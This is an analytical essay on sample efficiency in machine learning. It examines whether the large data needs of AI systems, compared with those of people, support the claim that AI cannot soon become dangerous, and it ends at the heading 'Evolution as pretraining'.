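# Sample inefficiency as a reason to dismiss AI capability: how the argument has held up

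## What sample efficiency means

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, measures how much experience a learner needs to reach a particular level of performance on a particular task, given what it already knows. The term comes from machine learning, where programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. If one program can tell cats from dogs after a hundred photographs and another needs ten thousand, the first is more sample efficient at that task.

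AI systems tend to compare badly with people on this measure. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) reports that language models, the systems behind chatbots, receive around four or five orders of magnitude more language than children do. Since at least the mid-2010s, some critics have concluded from gaps like this one that such systems cannot soon become capable enough to be dangerous. Judging that inference requires knowing what the numbers count, which differs between stages of a model's life.

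### Training and using a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters in stages, of which pretraining is the first and broadest. For pretraining, they collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The pretraining loss is the average error on text the model was not trained on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

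The natural sample here is a token, but tokens can be counted in two ways because developers can run the same text through the model more than once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the two counts with the formula D = U × N<sub>E</sub>, where U is the number of unique tokens, N<sub>E</sub> the number of passes over them (epochs) and D the total number of tokens processed. Sixteen passes over 200 million unique tokens, for example, bring the total processed to 3.2 billion, but sample efficiency concerns the 200 million. Paraphrased text is harder to count because it is neither quite new nor quite a repeat. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives each repeated or reworded token a weight between 0 (useless) and 1 (as useful as a fresh token). In its experiments, on models of up to 600 million parameters, the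 weight fell as the amount of recycled text increased.

All later training is called post-training. Some of it is fine-tuning on chosen examples, where a sample is a labelled example, meaning an input paired with the output the developer wants, such as a question with a good answer. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something and a reward or penalty adjusts it. Here a sample is one attempt with its reward. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as a program that verifies the answer to a mathematics problem. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that one common method has the model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, so the number of attempts can be a thousand times the number of tasks.

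Researchers have long tested reinforcement learning on video games, where a sample is usually one frame of the game. Atari 100k, a popular test on Atari games, counts steps instead. It allows 100,000 steps of four frames each, or 400,000 frames, which is roughly two hours of play.

Engineers call the use of a trained model inference. Someone types a prompt and the model responds, but its parameters don't change. A kind of learning can still happen, because a model given a few worked examples of a task in its prompt can often carry on in the same way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 model, named this in-context learning. It tested the model with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot), and with as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Each demonstration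 counts as a sample. The "shot" labels are older than that paper, and other researchers use "few-shot learning" more loosely, for any learning from a handful of examples, including learning that changes the parameters.

### Task, target, prior and data

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, gives a definition exact enough to calculate with:

Sample efficiency (task, score, algorithm) = 1 / (samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task)

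An algorithm that needs 100 million frames to reach a certain score is twice as efficient as one that needs 200 million. Dorner compares the frames needed to reach a fixed score, rather than the scores reached with a fixed number of frames, because twice the frames is twice the experience but twice the points in a game may not be twice the skill. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) instead defines data efficiency as the performance a system achieves with a given amount of data. Both definitions describe the learning curve, which plots performance on unseen cases against the number of training examples.

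Dorner's formula has no separate term for what the learner starts with, usually called its prior. This matters little when every learner starts each game from scratch, but a great deal when one of them is a person or a pretrained model. A learner's prior is everything in place before the first example, whether it comes from evolution, earlier experience, pretraining or a designer's choices. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, lists some priors that people seem to be born with, including the expectations that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small quantities can be compared. A post on the forum LessWrong calls sample efficiency "poorly defined without a specification of priors", which seems right. A complete statement of sample efficiency includes the task, the target level, the prior and the data used.

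An invented example shows what goes wrong when one of them is missing. Two programs learn to tell two species of warbler apart from labelled photographs. Learner A is simple and is designed to use little besides wing colour. Learner B is a large, flexible network that starts from random parameters. The table gives each program's error rate on new photographs, and the last column shows B's error rate when it is first pretrained on a million unlabelled pictures of other birds.

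| Labelled photographs | Learner A | Learner B | Learner B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 20% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 5% | 4% |

With the target at 20% error, A needs 100 photographs and B needs 1,000, so A is ten times as efficient. With the target at 5%, B needs 10,000 and A never gets there, because its curve has gone flat. After pretraining, B is also more efficient at the 20% target, needing only 10 photographs, a tenth of what A needs, with the same learning rule. Tucker and colleagues suggest treating this kind of help as equivalent to extra data, which makes the pretraining worth about 990 labelled photographs to B at that point on the curve. A stricter count would include the million unlabelled pictures, for a total of 1,000,010. Both counts are correct answers to different questions, and much of the dispute over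 human and machine learning is about which count to use.

Real learning curves cross too. In a study described in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), Perlich and colleagues compared a simple statistical method with a more flexible one on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with the simple method ahead on small samples and the flexible one ahead on large samples, a reversal that a single number cannot express. Tucker and colleagues assume for simplicity that more data always helps, but Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, found that about 14% of the curves in a large database either got worse at some stage as data grew or failed to show the usual diminishing returns. They used spreadsheet-style tables and mostly classical learners, so the 14% should not be applied to language models.

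### Compute efficiency and final skill

Compute efficiency is how much calculation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People often call training "efficient" without saying whether they mean compute efficiency or sample efficiency, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration that a great deal of extra computation can raise sample efficiency. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, they limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. The standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model soon overfitted, meaning that the model's predictions on new text got worse as it fitted its training text more closely. They got better results by strengthening weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual level, and by training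 several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models, which nobody can train, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

Compute efficiency can also improve without a gain in sample efficiency. Dorner cites Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, halved about every 16 months over six years. That trend doesn't require programs to learn from fewer images.

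Developers try to save whatever is scarce. While fresh text is plentiful, it makes sense to use more of it to save compute, so a poor record on sample efficiency may partly reflect a lack of effort to improve it. That incentive is shifting because compute is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at about 3% a year and the growth of pretraining compute at fourfold a year. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes the "slowrun" benchmark, a contest for the opposite case, in which text is fixed at 100 million tokens and compute is essentially unlimited.

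Sample efficiency is also separate from final skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that developers with unlimited data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge of the task, can reach whatever level of performance they want, and that the result reveals little about how well the system would learn something new. In Atari research, the most frames that any project used per game rose from 200 million to 90 billion between 2015 and the time of Dorner's study, and Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress in top scores to the extra frames. One algorithm, LASER, scored very well at 200 million frames but set no record for sample efficiency, because its scores rose steadily and rivals reached the lower scores on Dorner's list in fewer frames.

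Chollet wanted to measure intelligence, so he needed to control for skill gained through extensive training. Someone worried about what a system could do to a computer network has less reason to discount that skill, because a break-in does the same damage however much training came before it.

### Four quantities under one name

Four quite different amounts of data go by the name of sample efficiency in arguments about AI.

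Pretraining uses the most data, and its data count is the one quoted most often. The model starts with random parameters and whatever its designers built into the architecture. Leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and headline comparisons with children usually use this figure.

Interaction with an environment is the number of frames, steps or attempts that a system uses while acting and receiving rewards. It is hard to decide how to count experience that the system generates for itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, trained on some 40 million games against itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, says he would still care about the 40 million even if someone showed that only 100 of those games needed the outside simulator and the rest might as well have taken place "in its head". He argues that a person who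 replays a chess game in thought is not taking in anything new meanwhile, so for people the rehearsal replaces outside experience rather than adding to it. An engineer with a fragile robot would count only the real movements, since only those cost money and break things.

Counting only the examples in a prompt gives the smallest number of samples, from none to perhaps a hundred in the GPT-3 experiments. Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 had taken a step towards human sample efficiency when used, but was still inefficient in pretraining, where it saw far more text than a person does in a lifetime. Whether GPT-3 counts as sample-efficient therefore depends on which samples are included.

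Marginal data is the data an already trained system needs to learn one more skill, and marginal sample efficiency measures how little of it the system needs. This is the closest measure to how fast an educated adult picks up a new job. Patel thinks current models do very poorly on it because each skill takes hundreds of human experts writing examples and marking schemes, while a programmer learning another language needs nothing of the kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a much lower requirement of around 1,000 examples for some highly capable models, but a stronger model had generated those examples, so the skill already existed in that model and only had to be copied.

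Driving shows how easily the data needed to learn a new skill is confused with the data needed to build prior knowledge. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving companies have used data from billions of miles. But the teenager's hours are marginal data, added to sixteen or more years of seeing and moving, whereas the miles also have to supply most of the machine's prior knowledge. Byrnes grants that this comparison is unfair and offers a better one. He says nobody can take a general-purpose learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, add thirty hours of driving practice, and get a driver as good as a person. The LessWrong post is less pessimistic, giving odds of about 60% that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.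 Since the priors are roughly matched here, this disagreement is about learning itself.

Knowing how efficiently AI systems learn would not be enough to determine how dangerous they could become, or how soon. Tucker and colleagues noted in 2020 that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus had all commented that the need for so much data suggests limits in current techniques. Such limits can be reassuring or alarming. According to the LessWrong post, Byrnes and another writer, Yarrow Bouchard, both hold that today's algorithms lack something fundamental. Bouchard infers that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do more or less whatever a capable person can, is not close, since nobody knows how to supply what is missing. Byrnes expects that a far better algorithm remains to be found, and that it might need no more hardware than a single gaming computer.

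## The arguments that an inefficient learner is no threat

The case for treating data-hungry machines as harmless comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines need far more data than people do to learn the same things.
2. The gap will not close soon, and making today's systems bigger cannot close it.
3. Until it closes, machines cannot reach dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced cyberattack, help with biological weapons, or running AI research without human control.

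Therefore the danger is remote.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "the gap" means the same thing throughout, but often it doesn't. People who defend premise 1 usually cite the data needed for pretraining or for learning a game from scratch. Their reasons for premise 3 mostly concern marginal data, the amount needed to learn one more skill. A machine could be very inefficient by the first measure and tolerably efficient by the second, in which case the premises would not support the conclusion.

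Hardly anyone has published the whole argument. Yarrow Bouchard came closest in a late 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, but the third premise there concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than dangerous capability. Most well-known critics of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) asserted one or two of the premises and drew other conclusions.

### People learn from less

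Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, illustrated the first premise with handwriting and the video game Frostbite. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar written character can recognise other people's versions of it, break it into strokes and invent similar characters. The best neural networks of the time needed many examples of each character and could do much less with them. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN program had almost 500 times as much practice as a professional player and performed less than a tenth as well. Lake and colleagues add that a person can switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, with little or no retraining, so their complaint was about flexibility as well as speed of learning.

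A reviewer objected to Lake and colleagues that DQN starts with nothing, while a person brings years of related experience. They agreed and said this was their point: people never start from scratch, and machines shouldn't either. Premise 1 then becomes a claim about priors and learning rule together, and a machine that got good priors some other way might satisfy it without learning any differently. Lake and colleagues doubted that training ordinary networks on many related tasks would be enough.

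In *Deep Learning*, a critique of the field, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2018) makes the point with an invented word. A "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under the age of 21. Anyone who hears this definition can immediately say whether they have one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. Current chatbots handle made-up words like this easily, though only after pretraining on trillions of tokens, so whether the example now supports premise 1 depends on whether one counts the pretraining data.

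In March 2023, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, applied the comparison to language models. It described the mind as a system that "operates with small amounts of information", and ChatGPT as one that gorges on hundreds of terabytes.

The most quoted ratio, in Bouchard's essay, compares human professionals with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Bouchard credits AlphaStar with 60,000 years of play against itself, and makes the deliberately absurd assumption that professionals reach their level at 35 after playing sixteen hours a day since birth. That amounts to 23 years of play, so by this calculation people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The LessWrong post discussed earlier puts AlphaStar's self-play at 13,300 years, which would bring the ratio below 600.

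If premise 1 is about the total data a learner uses over its lifetime, a counterexample would be a machine that reaches a person's level in language, say, from no more experience than the person had. If it is about the extra data needed to learn something new, a counterexample would be a trained system that learns an unfamiliar skill from as few examples as an educated adult needs, provided its training data contained no examples of that skill.

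### Whether scale can close the gap

Premise 2 claims that bigger versions of current systems won't close the gap and that nothing else will close it soon. The critics argue almost entirely for the first claim.

Marcus supports this argument with an experiment from 1997. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even ones. The networks correctly copied some even numbers they had never seen but failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for example. An even number in binary always ends in 0, so nothing in training had required the last output to switch on. More even numbers would not have fixed this, and Marcus found that extra units and layers didn't either. He concluded that networks can fill in between their examples but can't go beyond the region the examples cover, and he sees their need for so much data as one symptom of that.

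The experiment shows that a learner can fail no matter how much data of the same kind it receives. It also suggests that adding odd numbers to the training data would get round the problem. Marcus concedes that with infinite data and infinite computing power "there might be little need for any other technique", but he objects that data are never infinite. How much that limits a developer depends on the task and on how much of the missing data the developer can buy.

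Lake and colleagues were more tentative. They suspected that training alone might never produce the mental equipment of an infant, "regardless of how much training data are available". They reasoned that evolution could try out different brain structures, whereas ordinary training only adjusts the connections within a structure that researchers have already fixed. But they sympathised with colleagues who hoped that bigger datasets and more computing power would be enough, and thought this was worth testing. Chollet wrote in 2019 that deep learning systems handle only situations close to those in their training data, but that methods derived from deep learning might later do better. Chomsky and colleagues objected to machine learning's "fundamentally flawed conception of language and knowledge", which more data would presumably not fix. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, was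 the bluntest. He said in a May 2025 interview, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that just scaling up language models was not going to produce human-level AI.

None of these critics says how much scale would help. Dwarkesh Patel does, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026. Patel starts from the scaling law in DeepMind's Chinchilla study, an equation that predicts pretraining loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

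L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss that no model of this kind can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grow, and neither affects the other. In an infinitely large model the second term disappears, so the developer can use less data and let the third term rise until the loss returns to its original value.

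When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation optimally between size and data, the second term is β/α times the third. Removing the second term therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of (1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>, which is about 8.5 with the Chinchilla study's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Patel puts the factor at roughly 10 and estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample efficient than these models. By those estimates, size alone cannot close the gap.

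This is a good argument, but only about models trained by the standard method the equation describes. Other methods have different constants. Kim and colleagues, for example, needed an estimated one-fifth as much text, mainly because they changed how they trained. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", which implies that better curves exist.

Only Bouchard argues at length that nothing will close the gap soon. Data efficiency has improved over the past decade, Bouchard says, but much too slowly to catch up in the next one, and brute force runs into physical limits. Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Bouchard adds that models can't learn from video the way they learn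 from text, and that for many skills the records don't exist, because therapists don't publish their sessions and companies negotiate in private.

These are obstacles to scaling, but they wouldn't stop someone from discovering a better algorithm. Bouchard accepts that the missing knowledge could come soon or take more than a century, and sees no particular reason to expect it soon. That would justify wide uncertainty, but it is harder to see how it justifies Bouchard's estimate of well under a 1 in 1,000 chance that AGI arrives before the end of 2032.

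Premise 2 would be hard to defend if the data needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by orders of magnitude within a few years, whatever the reason. Patel's version is easier to test, because it would fail if bigger models trained in the standard way needed much less than a tenth of the data.

### Skill without efficient learning

Premise 3 sounds most plausible to anyone who thinks of intelligence as efficient learning, and the best-known definition of that kind is Chollet's. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with allowance for its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience to new cases. Leaving out some averaging over different courses of training, the formula is:

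intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Chollet measures the last three quantities with algorithmic information theory, in which the information in something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Under his definition, if two systems start with the same priors and get the same practice on tasks they weren't prepared for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He hopes the definition will be useful for research, but says it is not the "one true" definition.

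Others have questioned how much of intelligence Chollet's definition covers. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC, the set of visual puzzles Chollet built to test his idea, may measure little more than aptitude for such puzzles. It also notes that his definition compares data efficiency rather than peak performance, so a system can't easily satisfy it by training on more data.

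That feature limits how far the definition supports premise 3. Even if an inefficient learner is unintelligent, it doesn't follow from Chollet's framework that the machine can't be dangerous. He separates the "intelligent system", which does the learning, from the "skill program" it produces. With a neural network, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. His definition rates the training algorithm, while any harm comes from the finished network.

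Chollet's example of skill without intelligence is a lookup table that stores a vast number of situations, each with the right action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats its action. It can hardly generalise, but with unlimited data it could master any video game. Chollet adds that filling such a table is impractical for many valuable real-world tasks, and cites a finding that 30 million examples were not enough to teach a network to drive. His framework therefore supports a narrower version of premise 3, that inefficient learners will fail at tasks for which nobody can collect or generate enough data, but it doesn't settle which dangerous tasks those are.

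Lake and colleagues describe a system that became highly skilled despite learning inefficiently. They estimate that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned from 100 million games or more, while the champion Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo beat him 4–1. The result may not carry over to messier tasks, because Go has fixed rules and a program can generate any number of games to learn from. Lake and colleagues never asserted premise 3. They say their article has little bearing on AI that doesn't try to imitate human thinking, and they quote a textbook's remark that artificial flight succeeded once engineers stopped imitating birds.

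Patel rejects the premise for common kinds of office work. Nobody would pay to train a programmer who had to read every public code repository on GitHub to become competent, but a company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Patel leaves open whether such models could also do AI research. AI companies hope to automate that research first and then have the automated researchers fix the inefficiency. If that worked, premise 2 would fail along with premise 3.

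Bouchard defends premise 3 by arguing that having a skill includes being able to adapt. When people say that someone can play StarCraft II, they assume the player can adjust to a strategy nobody has tried before. AlphaStar could not, and some top players have guessed that its win rate levelled off because the few opponents at its level met it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses. Bouchard thinks the machine would have the advantage in a best-of-five match played in one sitting, but the human would have it in a best-of-100 played over a month. Bouchard also argues that a slow learner will fail at most jobs because they keep changing, and considers research an especially clear case. As further support for the premise, Bouchard wrote that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, but AI systems have since proved new theorems, so this claim no longer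 supports it.

The argument about adaptation is stronger. A system that can't learn on the job probably can't cause some kinds of harm. But other kinds happen quickly, so adaptation matters less. An attacker who needs to get into a network only once is in a situation closer to the best-of-five match.

A system that had a dangerous capability but still needed orders of magnitude more data than a person would refute premise 3. The premise would gain support if systems kept stalling on dangerous tasks whose details change each time, however much training their developers gave them.

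### Who concludes that the danger is remote

LeCun openly concludes that such a learner is no threat. Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* LeCun's view that an existential threat from AI is "preposterously ridiculous". According to Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?*, when the Wall Street Journal asked him in October 2024 whether people should fear that AI would soon be powerful enough to be a hazard, he called the idea "complete B.S."

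LeCun has also spent years comparing machines unfavourably with teenagers learning to drive, small children and cats, but his stated grounds for dismissing the threat are the abilities machines lack, not how slowly they learn. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, a researcher leaving OpenAI had urged work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and LeCun answered that someone would first need a hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat". He said cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, but he didn't mention how much data they need. A machine that learned from as little data as a child would therefore not refute him if it still couldn't plan, but planning well would be a problem for his argument even if it took enormous training and premise 1 stayed true.

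In a 2018 aside, Marcus came close to concluding that an inefficient learner is no threat, writing that apocalyptic fears seemed "for now" to be science fiction. His largest fear was that the field would get stuck on one kind of model, and he also worried that disappointed investors might cause another collapse in funding. Later that year he published *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay in the magazine Nautilus. In it he denied that superintelligence was just around the corner and rejected the idea that deep learning would reach general intelligence with a little more time and data. He wanted researchers to combine deep learning with symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and variables, and if he was right, doing so would bring general intelligence closer.

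Chollet argued against runaway AI in a separate 2017 essay, for other reasons. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that intelligence depends on its situation and that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply points out that Go programs had just improved very fast without redesigning themselves, so an argument against self-improvement doesn't rule out rapid gains by other routes.

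Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull feared that machine learning would degrade science and debase ethics by building a false picture of language into technology. Fortune (2023) quotes them as saying that such programs are "stuck in a prehuman or nonhuman phase of cognitive evolution". On this view, the harm comes from relying on weak systems rather than from AI becoming too capable.

| | Premise 1: far more data | Premise 2: the gap will stay | Premise 3: no danger until it closes | Danger remote? |
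|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | Yes | Tentatively, for scaling | Not asserted | Not stated |
| Marcus | Yes | Yes, for deep learning alone | Only for general intelligence | "For now", in an aside |
| Chollet (2019) | Yes | For the methods of the time | No, data can buy skill | Not stated; argued in 2017 on other grounds |
| Chomsky and colleagues | Yes | Implied | Not asserted | No, they fear other harms |
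| LeCun | As an illustration | Yes, for language models | Argues from missing abilities | Yes |
| Bouchard | Yes | Yes | Yes, for AGI | Says only that AGI is far off |
| Patel | Yes | Yes, for scaling | Rejected for common office work, open for AI research | Not stated |

### The same gap, read as a warning

Steven Byrnes accepts premise 1 and agrees that scaling up current methods won't be enough, and this makes him more worried. When the LessWrong post described his conclusions and Bouchard's as nearly opposite, Byrnes replied that they sounded very compatible to him. The revised post says that the two agree about the algorithms and differ about risk and timing.

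Bouchard expects that whatever today's algorithms lack will take a long time to find. Byrnes argues that the brain already runs an algorithm with the missing ingredient, and does so on modest resources. His guess that a single gaming computer might be enough rests mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and less on sample efficiency. If he is right, the necessary hardware already exists, and the size of the gap between today's algorithms and the brain's indicates how far capability could jump once someone finds the algorithm. A commenter on the post added that a new method could spread quickly, as reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers did when it became central to training every leading model within about a year.

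Both views can be partly right, because one is mostly about when the discovery will come and the other about what happens afterwards. Even if Bouchard is right that the discovery is unlikely in any given year, a long wait would be less reassuring if it were followed by a sudden jump rather than slow progress.

The post's author thinks Byrnes and Bouchard both misread the gap. The author attributes it to several causes, whose importance depends on the comparison. Priors explain many of the most extreme ratios, for instance, while in self-driving the small size of the model that fits in a car probably matters most. The author also argues that most methods that could plausibly close the gap use extra computation. If so, closing it would take more computation than today's leading systems use, which makes Byrnes's sudden jump on a gaming computer unlikely. The author grants that a few algorithmic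 ideas are still missing but doesn't expect them to look exotic, so the wait may be shorter than Bouchard thinks.

A small experimental system that learned many unfamiliar tasks at human speed on cheap hardware would support Byrnes and be strong evidence against Bouchard's forecast. If learning steadily took less data but always required more computation in exchange, that would support the post's author. Many years without either development would support Bouchard on AGI, but would not settle how much damage an inefficient learner could do in the meantime.

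## How large the gap between people and machines is

Premise 1 is that machines need far more data than people do to learn the same things. Dividing the amount of data a machine uses by the amount a person uses gives a very large number, but there is much disagreement about what to count as a person's data.

### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words by age 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. A common estimate for a 12-year-old is half that. Patel says frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

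It is probably smaller. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's 200 million, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times, so a million-fold gap would take 200 trillion. Tokens are also shorter than words on average. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a set of lecture slides, credits a large language model with 30 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion words. Dividing that by 200 million words gives 100,000. (LeCun slips on the same conversion. He says a person reading 250 words a minute for twelve hours a day would need 450,000 years to get through the text, which is about right for 30 trillion words. Twenty trillion would take about 300,000 years.)

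The ratio also depends on the person's age. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay arguing that chatbots are not general intelligences, estimates that a four-year-old has heard at most 105 million words. That figure deliberately assumes an absurd 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, and the essay puts the likely total at least ten to a hundred times lower. Four-year-olds can hold a conversation, so by this count the ratio runs into the millions. But the model can also write software and answer questions about tax law. Sample efficiencies are only comparable at the same level of ability, and developers don't stop training a model once it talks as well as a child. So 100,000 is a reasonable ratio of language consumed, in line with Frank's four or five orders of magnitude, but it probably overstates the difference in efficiency.

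### Counting what the eye sends

Children don't learn from words alone. LeCun has argued for years that what they see amounts to more data than any collection of text. In an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun*, he put a four-year-old's total at about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces the working:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

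LeCun compared a child's 1.15 petabytes of data (1,150 terabytes) with 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. The child's total was more than fifty times as large.

The weak point in LeCun's estimate is the rate of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per second for each optic nerve fibre. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) projected videos of natural scenes onto guinea pig retinas and recorded from ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. The cells averaged 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on their type, so LeCun's figure was roughly eight times too high. In his 2025 slides he uses one byte per second instead, which reduces the child's total to 110 terabytes. He also raises the model's total to 90 terabytes, for 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each. He still concludes that the child has seen more, but the margin has fallen from fiftyfold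 to about 20%.

The measured rate also gives a total for an older child. At 10 bits per second each, a million fibres carry 10 million bits per second from one eye. The two eyes see mostly the same scene. If the second adds only a fifth more, the total over the roughly 200 million seconds that a child is awake before turning twelve is 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 300 terabytes.

A fair comparison has to measure the text by its information too, rather than by its disk space. English carries about one bit per character, because readers can largely predict each letter from the ones before it. At four characters to a token, 40 trillion tokens, about the most that any developer of open models has reported, hold 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. On these figures, the 12-year-old has received 15 times as much information.

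That factor is very uncertain. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* collects other measurements, about 2 to 3 bits per second in rabbits and 13 to 21 in guinea pigs, which would put the factor anywhere from about 3 to 30. Koch and colleagues also treated every cell as independent, although neighbouring cells carry some of the same information. The amount of information also falls along the path from eye to action. The table uses the same waking hours and the same allowance for the second eye in every row except the last, which is for the whole person.

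| Point of measurement | Bits per second | 12-year-old's total compared with 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive cells in one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 2,400 times as much |
| Optic nerve (Koch and colleagues) | 10 million | 15 times as much |
| Optic nerve, lower estimate (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 1.5 times as much |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | About 1/70 |
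| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | About 1/80,000 |

The last row comes from Zheng and Meister (2024), *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey of how fast people take in and act on information. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, each carrying about one bit. A champion at memorising shuffled cards takes in about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister treat 10 bits per second as a rough ceiling on how fast a person can learn from the senses, and calculate that someone who learned at close to that rate for a century, without sleep, would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

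If that count is right, the sensory objection fails and the gap returns to nearly 100,000. But *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure covers only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. People might take in much more than they act on.

Zheng and Meister doubt it, citing kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines at orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so a brain that adjusted perfectly to its surroundings would have learned log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this figure measures what the kitten retained, whereas a token count measures what developers put in front of a model. Sample efficiency is defined so that everything the kitten looked at counts as data, and if it learned only two bits from all of that, it was a very inefficient learner.

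So it is defensible to count visual data at the optic nerve, but a bit of vision and a bit of text may not be equally useful. LeCun argues that the redundancy of video helps, because a system that learns by predicting one part of its data from another needs the parts to be related. His experience suggests that this redundancy is hard to exploit. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he had worked on prediction from video for at least ten years before prediction from text took off, and that video proved much harder.

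Patel replies more directly that blind and deaf people may lack skills that depend on the missing sense, but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Someone blind from birth never receives the 300 terabytes of visual data, and people who are both deaf and blind can still reach general intelligence. Patel cites no study, and the further claim that deaf people take in far fewer than 200 million words is doubtful, since signing is language too. The point about vision seems right, though. If people can do without the largest stream of data and lose little general intelligence, that stream can't be what makes up for the trillions of words people never get.

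Even a blind child learns from more than words, by moving around, handling objects and finding out what happens when things fall. Patel allows for this by estimating that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has had 3,000 times as much data as a person if the human figure is 10 billion, and 300 times as much if it is 100 billion. Many models also train on images, which would push the ratio back up.

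### Evolution as pretraining

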